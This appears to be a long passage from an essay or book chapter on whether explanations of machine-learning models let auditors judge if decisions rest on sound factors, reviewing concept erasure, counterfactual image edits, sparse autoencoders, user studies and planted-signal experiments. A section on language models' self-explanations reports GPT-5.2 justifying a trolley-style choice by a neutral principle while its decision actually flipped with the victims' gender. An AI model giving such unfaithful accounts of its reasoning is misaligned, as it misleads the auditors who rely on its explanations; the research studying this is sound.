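Concept-based explanations describe a prediction in terms of concepts such as "stripes" or "harbour". Before a network gives an answer, it converts the picture into a long list of numbers, which gives the picture's position in a representation space. Most concept-based explanations assume that the network represents each concept as a direction in this space, so the further a picture lies in the "harbour" direction, the more strongly the network has registered that concept.

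In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) find these directions without example pictures. They list concepts and write several captions for each. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, converts the captions into directions, and a linear formula translates between CLIP's representation and that of the network under study. The researchers then erase a concept by removing its direction from a picture's representation and check whether the network's answer changes.

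The researchers look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the answer when every other concept on the list is erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. In their examples, "harbour" alone was enough for some pictures of ships, and "forest" alone for some pictures of deer. An auditor can see at once that "harbour" is a poor basis for identifying a ship, since ships also sail on the open sea. A few small sets accounted for a large majority of the pictures in each group the researchers examined.

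The main weakness is the list. A factor that nobody put on it cannot appear in the explanation, and a listed concept that resembles it may appear instead. Suppose a network recognises ships by a fine ripple in the water that has no name. Its score is the length of the picture's representation along the ripple direction, and it answers "ship" if the score is at least 0.7. Suppose also that the directions for "ripple" and "harbour" overlap, with a cosine of 0.6. If $z$ is the representation, $r$ the ripple direction and $h$ the harbour direction, all of length 1, erasing the harbour changes the score from $r\cdot z$ to

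$$r\cdot z-(h\cdot z)(r\cdot h)$$

For a picture that points exactly in the ripple direction, erasing the harbour direction lowers the score from 1 to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The answer changes, and the explanation attributes the change to the harbour, although the network's rule concerns only the ripple. The experiment correctly shows that erasing the direction changes the answer, but it is a mistake to assume that the direction contains only what its name suggests. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that erasing one concept can in practice alter the strength of others on the list.

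CRAFT, a method in Fel's thesis, avoids the fixed list by extracting concepts from the network automatically. It also estimates how important each one is. The concepts have no names, so someone has to look at the pictures in which a concept is strong and decide what they have in common. The reader's expectations therefore still affect the explanation, but at a later stage.

### Changing the picture until the answer changes

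Another approach is to alter an image until the model's answer changes, then compare the two versions. The altered image serves as a counterfactual explanation. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes.

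For each classifier, the researchers trained image-generating networks to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. The training rewarded realistic images that stayed close to the original and discouraged changes that did not affect the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of images separately, without knowing which version was which. They recorded every difference they noticed, using their own words rather than a preset list.

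The versions differed most often in the colour of the lesion. In most pairs one version was darker, usually the malignant one, and dermatologists also treat dark pigment as a warning sign. But the classifiers also responded to the texture, hair and pinkness of the surrounding skin. In one case, an app mistook a harmless lesion for melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked visible grooves. Some of these attributes raised one classifier's estimate of malignancy and lowered another's. DeGrave and colleagues think saliency maps would have missed most of what they found, because tints and textures spread over the whole image and several attributes of a lesion occupy the same spot.

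They checked the finding about pinkness without the generator by shifting the colour of 20,260 real images by a known amount and running the classifiers again. Pinker images got malignancy scores up to 0.17 lower from a classifier called DeepDerm and higher scores from an app called Scanoma, as the edited pairs had suggested. This independent test confirmed both the factor, an overall tint, and the direction of its effect. Lighting and camera settings can produce the same tint, so a dermatologist would almost certainly call it an unsound factor.

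For most other attributes no such test was possible, because existing techniques cannot reliably add a feature such as an irregular pattern of pigment without changing anything else. Some edits also remain ambiguous. Many of the malignant versions had darker skin around the lesion, which could mean that the classifiers respond to skin tone, lighting or the camera's exposure. Any of these would be worrying, but each would need a different remedy.

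Also, the dermatologists could report only differences they could see and describe. If a generator darkens a mole and makes invisible changes like those in adversarial examples, the dermatologists will attribute the whole effect to the darkening.

*RoentMod*, a tool for editing chest X-rays, works in the opposite direction. The user names a finding, and the tool adds it to a real image. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), who introduced the tool, had two radiologists inspect 800 edited X-rays, and the radiologists judged about 93% realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, the requested finding was present in 89 to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and small nodules, partly because they appeared less often when requested.

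The researchers then took X-rays with no recorded disease, added one finding at a time and ran four diagnostic models on the edited images. Adding any one finding changed the models' scores for all the others, even though fluid in the lungs, for example, should not affect a hernia score. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned, in part, that sick patients tend to have several things wrong with them.

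Some of the increase may be correct, because the edits sometimes added more than intended. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images to which the tool was meant to add only fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50% of those meant to show other conditions. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart in those images was often right. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool may make subtle changes that radiologists cannot see, and a model could react to those.

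Retraining provides evidence that does not depend on how models react to edited images. The researchers trained a new model on real X-rays and edited versions of them, then measured its AUC on real X-rays. On images from a hospital in Spain, the AUC for hernia was 0.90, compared with 0.78 for a model trained on the same real X-rays alone. For pneumonia it rose only from 0.66 to 0.68, and for lung masses it fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.83. The edits taught the model something about real disease, at least for some findings. However, every edited image contained exactly one added finding, and the new model learned to underrate a second finding when one was already present.

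An auditor can use this method to test any suspected factor that can be put into words and drawn convincingly, but it doesn't help find factors that nobody suspects.

### Judging a network's internal features

Researchers can also look inside the network and try to label its parts. The basic units are neurons, each of which produces one number for a given input. On the standard view, most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things and so have no useful label. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of many neurons as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person then reads the texts that activate a feature and decides what it represents.

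In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used such labels to repair a model. They built a classifier on a small language model to tell from a short biography whether someone was a nurse or a professor. In the training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man, so the classifier could succeed by using gender alone. On a balanced set of biographies, it identified the profession only about 62% of the time.

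The researchers picked out the internal features that most influenced the answer, read examples of each and removed those they judged irrelevant to a person's profession, such as features for words associated with women. Accuracy on the balanced set rose to about 88%. After further training on the original biased data, with those features still removed, the classifier reached 93%, as good as one trained on balanced data.

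This is close to a complete success for the audit argument. People identified the factors, judged them and used those judgements to improve the model, without needing biographies of male nurses or female professors. But gender is a familiar concept that leaves obvious traces in words, and everyone involved knew that it should not decide the answer. In a network that analyses X-rays, the images that activate a feature might share only a slight difference in grain. The autoencoder's features also only approximate the network's activity, so part of that activity remains unlabelled.

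Even complete labels would not always show whether a decision rests on sound factors, because a decision can draw on thousands of features. In the example with 1,000 weak measurements, labeling every measurement perfectly would not have made the total any easier to judge.

### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can state what its answer depended on, so the reader does not have to name the factor. But the statement may be wrong, because the model produces it the same way as any other text. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help predict what a model will do next.

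They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases from seven datasets, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Five other language models then tried to predict its answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

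$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes on balance.

A sensible explanation might help even if it did not describe how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful in all five model families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations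 and 31.7% with the substitutes. In every family, the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Given the case and the answer, another capable model could therefore have guessed most of what the explanations conveyed.

The errors are also a concern for audits. In 5 to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An auditor who read only the first explanation would have approved the decision as following a neutral principle, even though it depended on the victims' gender.

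This kind of concealed bias was not typical, though. When models predicted income, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. For breast cancer, they were 1.83 times as common when the cases differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues think that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts. Results varied by subject, with an average gain of 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

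Randomness explains some of the shortfall, since nobody can fully predict a model that gives different answers to the same question, but it isn't the main cause. For one model, Qwen3-32B, always knowing the most likely answer would have given a gain of 78%, while the explanations gave a gain of 36%.

The predictors in these tests were language models, so the figures do not measure how much a human auditor would learn. The models being explained also had no evident reason to hide anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would carry over to a model trying to conceal its reasoning.

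Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text helped the predictors too. If a model explains its answer only after giving it, the auditor has no earlier reasoning to compare with the explanation, and can test the explanation only by changing the case and asking again.

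## The background knowledge needed to judge a factor

Auditors who have identified the property a model responds to still have to decide whether it is a good basis for a decision. The third premise of the audit argument is that they know enough to do this. That premise can fail even when the rule is fully visible, as in a credit-scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. The lender gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six to 17 months, and 27 points for a year and a half to about three and a half years. Applicants could not get back to 39 points until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Anyone can follow this rule, but few people could say why someone who has just moved in should be a better risk than someone who moved in two years ago, or whether the lender had discovered a real pattern.

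Selbst and Barocas (2018), who mention this system in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two ways a model can be hard to understand. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complicated and interdependent that nobody can work out in their head how it turns inputs into outputs. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot find a sensible explanation for why they hold. People faced with a nonintuitive rule have nothing to reason from, not even the contrary expectation they would have if the rule were counterintuitive. One example of such a rule, from the law professor Paul Ohm, is an advertiser choosing which shoes to show people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast.

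Restricting models to causal factors would not solve this problem. Selbst and Barocas point out that the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation, since mood, sleep and food all affect what people do. Proof that a factor is a cause would show that it is sound, but people without that proof would find it just as odd.

### From description to verdict

Explanation methods and laws that require lenders to give reasons both make a model less inscrutable, but neither gives people grounds for thinking that its rules are good. An explanation of the asthma rule, for example, only describes the rule, and doctors judge it by what they know about lungs. Selbst and Barocas call this knowledge intuition and include professional expertise in it, so it is much the same as task knowledge. They argue that people usually rely on it to move from describing a rule to judging it, without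 noticing.

They illustrate this step by supposing that the pneumonia model had given weight to skin cancer instead of asthma. Doctors know of no reason why skin cancer would be connected with surviving pneumonia, but they also have no good reason to dismiss the connection as an accident of the data. The model's explanation could be as clear and faithful as the one about asthma, and doctors still would not know whether the factor was sound.

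People can also find a story too easily. While writing about the wolves and huskies, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had stood in the snow and had to look it up. They had found the story convincing either way. Confusing the two animals would not have changed the verdict on snow, because snow is not part of either animal, but with less familiar factors people may have only the story to judge by.

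### Why the explanation cannot supply the missing knowledge

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give this problem a formal treatment. They separate three things that people might understand. The task boundary divides inputs according to their correct answers, and the model boundary divides them according to the answers the model gives. Model error covers the inputs where the two disagree. If $f(x)$ is the correct answer for an input $x$ and $g(x)$ is the model's answer, then

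$$z(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)\neq g(x)\\ 0 & \text{if } f(x)=g(x)\end{cases}$$

Methods such as LIME and SHAP calculate their explanations from the model, so they can improve people's understanding of the model boundary, which is how the model maps inputs to predictions. But an auditor wants to know about the model's errors, which also depend on the task boundary, or how inputs map to correct answers. Chen and colleagues prove that once people have seen the model's prediction for a case, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot improve their understanding of the task boundary or of model error unless they bring their own knowledge of the task.

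Their illustration is an alien who knows no human language and has to judge a model that sorts texts by topic. The model labels a text "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". Suppose that the text reports the profits of a company that makes basketball shoes, and that two newspapers use this same model. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The explanation depends only on the model and the text, so it highlights "basketball" whatever the correct topic is.
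2. One newspaper files reports like this under sports and the other files them under business. The prediction is therefore right at the first newspaper and wrong at the second.
3. The alien sees the same text, prediction and highlighted word at both newspapers, and so has to reach the same conclusion at both.
4. The explanation therefore cannot help the alien tell whether the prediction is wrong.
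5. If sports and business are the only topics, anyone who knows whether the prediction is wrong also knows the correct topic. The explanation cannot help the alien find that either.

The alien learns that the model associates "basketball" with sports. Someone who reads English and knows how the second newspaper files its reports can also see that the model relies on the wrong word. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of task knowledge that make this possible. Knowledge of relevance means knowing whether a factor should count at all, and knowledge of mechanism means knowing how it should count. Spotting the error in the asthma rule took knowledge of mechanism.

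The proof assumes that the prediction already contains the model's best guess. Many models also produce a probability, and a text classified as "sports" with a probability of 51% is more likely to be misclassified than one with 99%. An alien who saw the probabilities could use them to find likely errors, but only if the probabilities are accurate, which somebody has to check by comparing them with correct answers. That comparison would then provide the missing information about $f$. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information to explanations, for example by reporting how often the model is right when it relies on a particular word.

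The theorem concerns single predictions, while an auditor usually wants to judge a whole model. The two-newspaper example still applies, because even a thousand explanations would be identical at both newspapers. For people who do have task knowledge, though, a single prediction is too narrow a test. The students in the wolf experiment needed explanations to predict that the classifier would fail on other pictures, but they could spot an error without one because they could see which animal was in each picture.

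### Taking people's knowledge away

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people in the United States guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles that gave only an age and a level of education, along with a prediction and the feature that had supposedly mattered most. The researchers made up the predictions and explanations, which let them control how well these fitted common beliefs. For 106 participants, they replaced the words "education" and "age" with "feature A" and "feature B".

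Participants who could not read the feature names agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% for those who could. Half of the predictions went against common sense, such as a high income for a middle-aged person with no schooling beyond middle school, but only participants who could read the names were able to notice this. Because the predictions were invented, these figures measure how readily people agreed but not whether they were right to.

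The researchers asked the other 136 participants which feature mattered more and whether income rose with each. Only 70 gave the expected answers, that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. Even for a subject as familiar as income, about half of the participants would have judged the factors by different standards. The table shows how often the 70 agreed with the predictions.

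| Predicted income | Feature given as the reason | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High for young graduates, low for older people with little schooling | Education | 90.7% |
| The same | Age | 83.6% |
| Low for young graduates, high for older people with little schooling | Age | 25.0% |
| The same | Education | 22.1% |

The first two rows have the same predictions and differ only in the reason, so the gap of seven percentage points measures the effect of the explanation. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small given that the second reason implies a 24-year-old earns a lot because of being 24. Participants still agreed about five times out of six. In the last two rows, a sensible reason (young people earn less) for an implausible prediction did only three points better than an absurd one (graduates earn less), and that difference could easily be due to chance.

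These participants seem to have judged the answer far more than the reason for it. That was reasonable, since their task was to guess incomes and a bad reason does not make a plausible guess wrong. But an auditor has to object to a bad reason even when the answer looks right. Chen and colleagues note that the experiment does not directly test their theorems, though it does show that people are more accepting when they know less.

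### The dilemma

Whether people have the necessary knowledge depends partly on what the model is for. In emulation tasks, the model imitates human judgement, for example by recognising objects or sorting texts by topic, and people's answers count as correct. In discovery tasks, such as detecting fake reviews or predicting who will commit another crime, the model looks for patterns that people do not already know. Most real tasks lie between the two.

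People who use explanations to audit a model can't tell from their existing knowledge whether to accept a factor that is new to them. If they can judge every factor from what they already know, the model has added little that is new.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, uses a version of this dilemma to argue that requiring machine learning to be explainable defeats the purpose of using it. He imagines a lender whose model explains each decision. A human checker would overrule the model if it refused someone for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, but not if it approved someone for having little debt compared with their savings and a high income compared with their rent. To make these judgements, the checker must already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that the lender could then write those considerations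 into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. He would keep machine learning for decisions that need no explanation, such as flagging a mole for a biopsy.

The last step of this argument does not follow, because knowing which considerations are acceptable is not enough to write a program. A lender may know that income and debt are both acceptable without knowing how much each should count. In the small loan model, training finds those weights, 0.3 and −0.4. With photographs, people often cannot write the rule at all. They know that snow should not count when telling a husky from a wolf, but they cannot list the instructions for recognising a husky's face. A model can therefore be useful even if none of the factors it relies on would surprise people.

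However, this reply leaves part of the model unaudited. Someone who knows that debt should lower the score, but not by how much, would notice if it raised the score but could not tell whether −0.4 was right and −0.2 wrong.

### Recognising bad factors

Another reply is that people can recognise a bad factor without being able to list the good ones. When LIME showed that a classifier was using the word "Posting" to identify atheists, anyone could see at once that the word was irrelevant, without needing a rule against it. Robbins's checker needs a complete list of good factors only to approve every factor, and common sense may be enough to catch some of the bad ones.

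An experiment by Carton and colleagues, described in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans* (Lai, Carton and Tan, 2020), provides some evidence for this difference. People judged whether online comments were toxic, and explanations made them less likely to call a harmless comment toxic but more likely to miss a toxic one. The researchers suspected that people could easily dismiss a phrase the model had wrongly picked out, but had trouble finding toxic phrases it had missed. An auditor who reads a list of factors may have the same trouble noticing that an important one is missing.

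Catching the obvious faults also provides little evidence that the model's other factors are sound. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, observes that anyone with some knowledge of the respiratory system could spot the asthma problem and have the model retrained. The deeper worry is that the model may contain other faults that nobody has spotted. If an auditor removes every absurd factor, the remaining ones may be sound or may only look normal.

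Experts' knowledge can be useful even if they do not understand every factor. Suppose the lender adds the hour of application to the small loan model, and the hour can raise or lower the score by at most 0.05. An auditor does not know whether the hour is related to repayment. But whatever the hour, the lender will approve applicants with a high income and no large debts, who score 0.80 without it, and refuse those with large debts, who score 0.40 or 0.10. The auditor can therefore judge the rest of the model and knows that the hour can change the decision only for people with a low income and no large debts, who score exactly 0.50 without it.

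This works because the unfamiliar factor has much less effect on the decision than the familiar ones. In a model that adds up a thousand weak factors, no single factor has much effect on most decisions, but the factors that nobody understands may together determine nearly all the decisions.

### Investigating a surprising factor

People can also learn whether a strange factor is sound. Robbins considers a diagnostic model that gives weight to a very specific eye colour. Doctors could not tell from the explanation whether this was acceptable, but they could test whether that colour is associated with the disease. If it is, the finding is useful to medicine. He thinks this still does not justify requiring explanations, because doctors could then add eye colour to an ordinary program and would no longer need the model to make decisions.

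Even so, the model would have been the source of the discovery, and doctors would have learned from the explanation what to test, though they would still have needed a study of patients. Robbins's argument therefore counts against using the model's decisions before anyone has investigated, and much less against using machine learning at all.

Such studies are practical for a few named factors. They are much harder for a weak signal, which may require hundreds of cases to detect, and nobody can design one for a texture no one has identified. Many models are also retrained regularly and may pick up new factors before researchers finish testing the old ones.

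A model trained to detect fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. Chen and colleagues first mention the word as something people know should not count, so its appearance in an explanation suggests an error. Later they use it as an example of what people could learn from a model. The fake reviews in the data came from paid writers describing hotels in Chicago. People who invent a stay are less likely to name a particular street or neighbourhood, so they may name the city instead.

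Both descriptions are partly right. The word "Chicago" would probably be useless for detecting fake reviews of Boston hotels, but a lack of local detail might be a sign of a fake review in any city. An auditor who rejected "Chicago" would have removed both an accident of the data and a real pattern.

Lai and colleagues propose tutorials that teach people the less obvious patterns a model has found, so that they can make better use of its explanations. This could help people work with a good model, but it is a flawed preparation for an audit, because people who learn about fake reviews from the model will also learn its mistakes. They would approve of the model's reliance on "Chicago" because they had learned to see the word as a sign of a fake review. To avoid this, the tutorials would need evidence from outside the model, such as reviews from other cities.

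### When people overrule a model

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while they decided whether to follow a model. Half of them used real census records with nine features to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The others read online biographies and picked each person's profession from five options. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's prediction and an explanation. For half of the cases, the explanation was a set of LIME scores. For the other half, it was two similar cases from the training data, each shown with the model's prediction and the correct answer.

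Chen, Liao and colleagues identified three ways people came to reject a prediction. Some had a strong view of the answer before they considered the explanation. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others used their knowledge of the features to find fault with the explanation, for instance because it gave too little weight to age. The third way was to notice signs that the model was unreliable, such as wrong predictions for both similar cases.

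The researchers deliberately included many cases that the model got wrong, so it was right only 62.5% of the time. The table shows how often the participants were right.

| Task | Alone | With LIME scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People who saw the similar cases did better than either people or the model did alone. Copying the correct answers shown with those cases would have made them right only 60 to 63% of the time, so they did more than copy. The result also fits the theorem about explanations derived from the model alone. LIME scores describe only the model, while the similar cases came with correct answers, which gave people some information about the task boundary.

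The sample was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Nobody saw predictions without explanations, so the study cannot separate the effect of the LIME scores from the effect of being told the model's answer. The study is mainly valuable for the participants' comments, which show how they reached their decisions.

### Familiar but wrong, strange but right

In 31 cases with LIME scores, the model was wrong and the participant, working alone, had been right. In 18 of them, the participant switched to the model's answer. In eight of the 18, they said they knew too little about the case and deferred to the model. In six, they found the explanation reasonable, although some had looked at only a few of the features. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation but accepted the prediction anyway. Missing knowledge was therefore only one of the reasons, since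 some participants knew enough to object.

Participants also made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct predictions. In six of the 95 cases where both they and the model had been right, they switched to a wrong answer after seeing the LIME scores. They did so mainly because they disliked something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature.

People can also make a strange prediction seem plausible by adding an explanation that did not come from the model, whether or not the prediction is right. One participant saw the model predict "professor" for a biography full of medical terms, decided that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction.

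Selbst and Barocas discuss a similar story about job applicants. One company found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the preinstalled one. An executive explained that installing a browser shows that someone is an informed consumer who makes active choices. This explanation is plausible and may be true, but the ease of inventing it is no evidence for it. If the result had been the reverse, someone could have said that people who like to try new software also like to try new jobs.

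When nobody can explain why a factor predicts an outcome, people fall back on a default. According to Selbst and Barocas, researchers who use explanations to find faults tend to remove factors that are obviously wrong and keep those that are merely strange. Some lawyers prefer to exclude strange factors unless someone can justify them. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model selects applicants by their taste in music, which predicts job performance but is also correlated with a legally protected characteristic, such as race. They argue that courts should presume the model is using the protected characteristic unless the employer can show otherwise. Selbst and Barocas object that some unknown and harmless trait might affect both taste and performance, and an employer who cannot identify it would have to give up a legitimate model.

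The US Federal Reserve has been similarly cautious, advising lenders to use features with a visible connection to creditworthiness. A lender that followed this advice would probably have to stop using typing errors in an email address as a feature, although they predicted default well at the German furniture shop.

Either default can be sensible when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A hospital might tolerate a strange factor in a model that offers some patients an extra scan, but not in one that sends patients home. However, people can judge how harmful each mistake would be without learning anything about the factor. Selbst and Barocas therefore also want developers to document how and why they built the model as they did, so that people can question those choices when the model's rules make no sense to them.

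## Experiments on whether people detect flawed models

Researchers can test all four premises of the audit argument together by giving people a model with a known flaw and explanations of its decisions, then asking whether they would use the model. The wolf and husky experiment did this with one bad model and 27 students. Later experiments added sound models, which people should accept, and comparison groups that saw no explanations.

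### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues built flaws into image networks by adding a signal to the training images of one class. They trained the networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, or tell ten breeds of dog apart. The signal was the hospital tag "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In one version, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays in the pre-puberty class. They count the tag and the stripes as visible signals and the blur as a non-visible one.

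A network may ignore a signal in its training data, so the researchers measured each model's reliance with a spurious score. They took pictures without the signal that the model had placed in some other class, added the signal, and counted how many the model then moved into the class that had carried it in training. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer for a picture $x$, $x^{+}$ is the same picture with the signal added, and $c$ is that class, then

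$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr\bigl[f(x^{+})=c \,\bigm|\, f(x)\neq c\bigr]$$

A model counted as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals. If that signal was the tag, for example, pasting it onto 100 X-rays of older teenagers would make the model classify more than 85 of them as pre-pubescent. A model counted as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

The researchers then compared explanations of flawed and normal models using three measures:

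- The known-signal measure is for an auditor who suspects the tag and looks at pictures that have it. It compares the flawed model's explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, so a high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure is for an auditor who does not know about the tag and sees only ordinary pictures. It compares the flawed model's explanations with a normal model's. A high value is bad, because the flawed model's explanations would then look perfectly ordinary.
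- The false alarm measure compares the two models' explanations of pictures with the tag. A high value is bad here too, because a normal model would then look as if it relied on the tag.

The researchers compared heat maps using a standard index of how alike two images look. They counted values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of a picture with random noise added.

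| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

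The maps marked the tag fairly well for someone who knew to look for it, but they did not mark the blur even for someone who knew about it. Guided Backpropagation came closest to the ideal map of the tag but also gave the most false alarms, which fits the earlier finding that its maps barely depend on what a network has learned.

False alarms matter because most of the models an auditor sees may be sound. Suppose one model in ten relies on a tag, and maps highlight the tag for 90% of those models and 50% of the others. Among 100 models, the maps would highlight the tag for 9 flawed ones and 45 sound ones, so five out of six alarms would be false.

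The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But on their own scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the maps from flawed and normal models were only weakly similar, so the maps did differ. An auditor could hardly have used this difference, though, because an auditor normally has one model and no sound copy to compare it with. Also, when an X-ray has no tag, the map has no tag to highlight.

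The other two types of explanation had the same limitation. TCAV, the concept-testing method of Kim and colleagues, revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it did not reveal the blur. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, the scores for flawed and normal models looked alike. Ranking the training pictures by their influence on a prediction could expose the tag, but only if the auditor started from a picture with a tag.

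Searching for concepts automatically did not reliably avoid this problem with the one method Adebayo and colleagues examined. The method cuts pictures into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the models might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or, as a control, only the model's predictions. They then rated whether they would recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

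| | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, flawed model | Warned, normal model | Warned, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the flawed model. This may be because each TCAV score is labelled with a concept, so people in this group did not have to work out what a highlighted patch meant.

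The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective for people without a warning, though the median ratings are slightly more favourable. Unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the normal model a 4 and the flawed one a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. These explanations therefore made people less willing to recommend the flawed model, but only lowered its rating to the middle of the scale, and an auditor who is undecided does not stop a bad model from being used. The medians are also rough, since people who had been warned but saw no explanations rated the flawed model higher than the normal one.

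### The information in the maps

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticise the measures, not the study with people. They made artificial heat maps for a simple task, some ideal and some pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. Someone who saw only these scores would not realise that half of the maps contained no information.

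Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human reader with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model is flawed. The classifier's accuracy is the explanation method's score, and random guessing would score 50%. For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. It was right 82% of the time with the ideal maps and 51% of the time with the noise.

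With real methods, the classifier did far better than guessing. On one set of pictures, it recognised flawed models from Integrated Gradients maps 99 to 100% of the time, whether the planted signal was a small square, a stripe or faint noise over the whole picture. It did just as well on pictures that lacked the signal and belonged to other classes, where people could see nothing suspicious in the maps. On the other set, its accuracy was 72 to 83% overall and 59 to 69% on pictures of that kind.

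Maps can therefore contain evidence of a flaw that the reader does not know about. But the classifier had been trained on 140 models with the correct answer for each, an advantage no auditor has, and the flawed ones all relied on the same signal as those in the test. To train such a classifier for a real audit, someone would have to know the signal already and plant it in dozens of models. It would be easier to test for the signal directly. Any other consistent difference between the flawed and unflawed models could also have helped the classifier. Cardozo and colleagues write that people often cannot perceive the information, so their result supports the first premise of the audit argument but leaves the second in doubt.

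### SHAP and a model built to be readable

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP in these experiments. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner tested both in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023), using networks that detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a false signal (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area) to between 0 and 100% of the X-rays that showed the condition. The test images contained the same signal, so the networks looked more accurate as it became more common. When every X-ray with an enlarged heart carried the signal, the AUC was almost 1.

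They compared five post-hoc methods with Attri-Net, a classifier that draws a map for each disease and then predicts from that map by logistic regression. To score a method, they selected X-rays where adding the signal changed the prediction, and measured how much of the signal lay in the 10% of pixels the method ranked highest. They also checked whether adding the signal changed the explanation.

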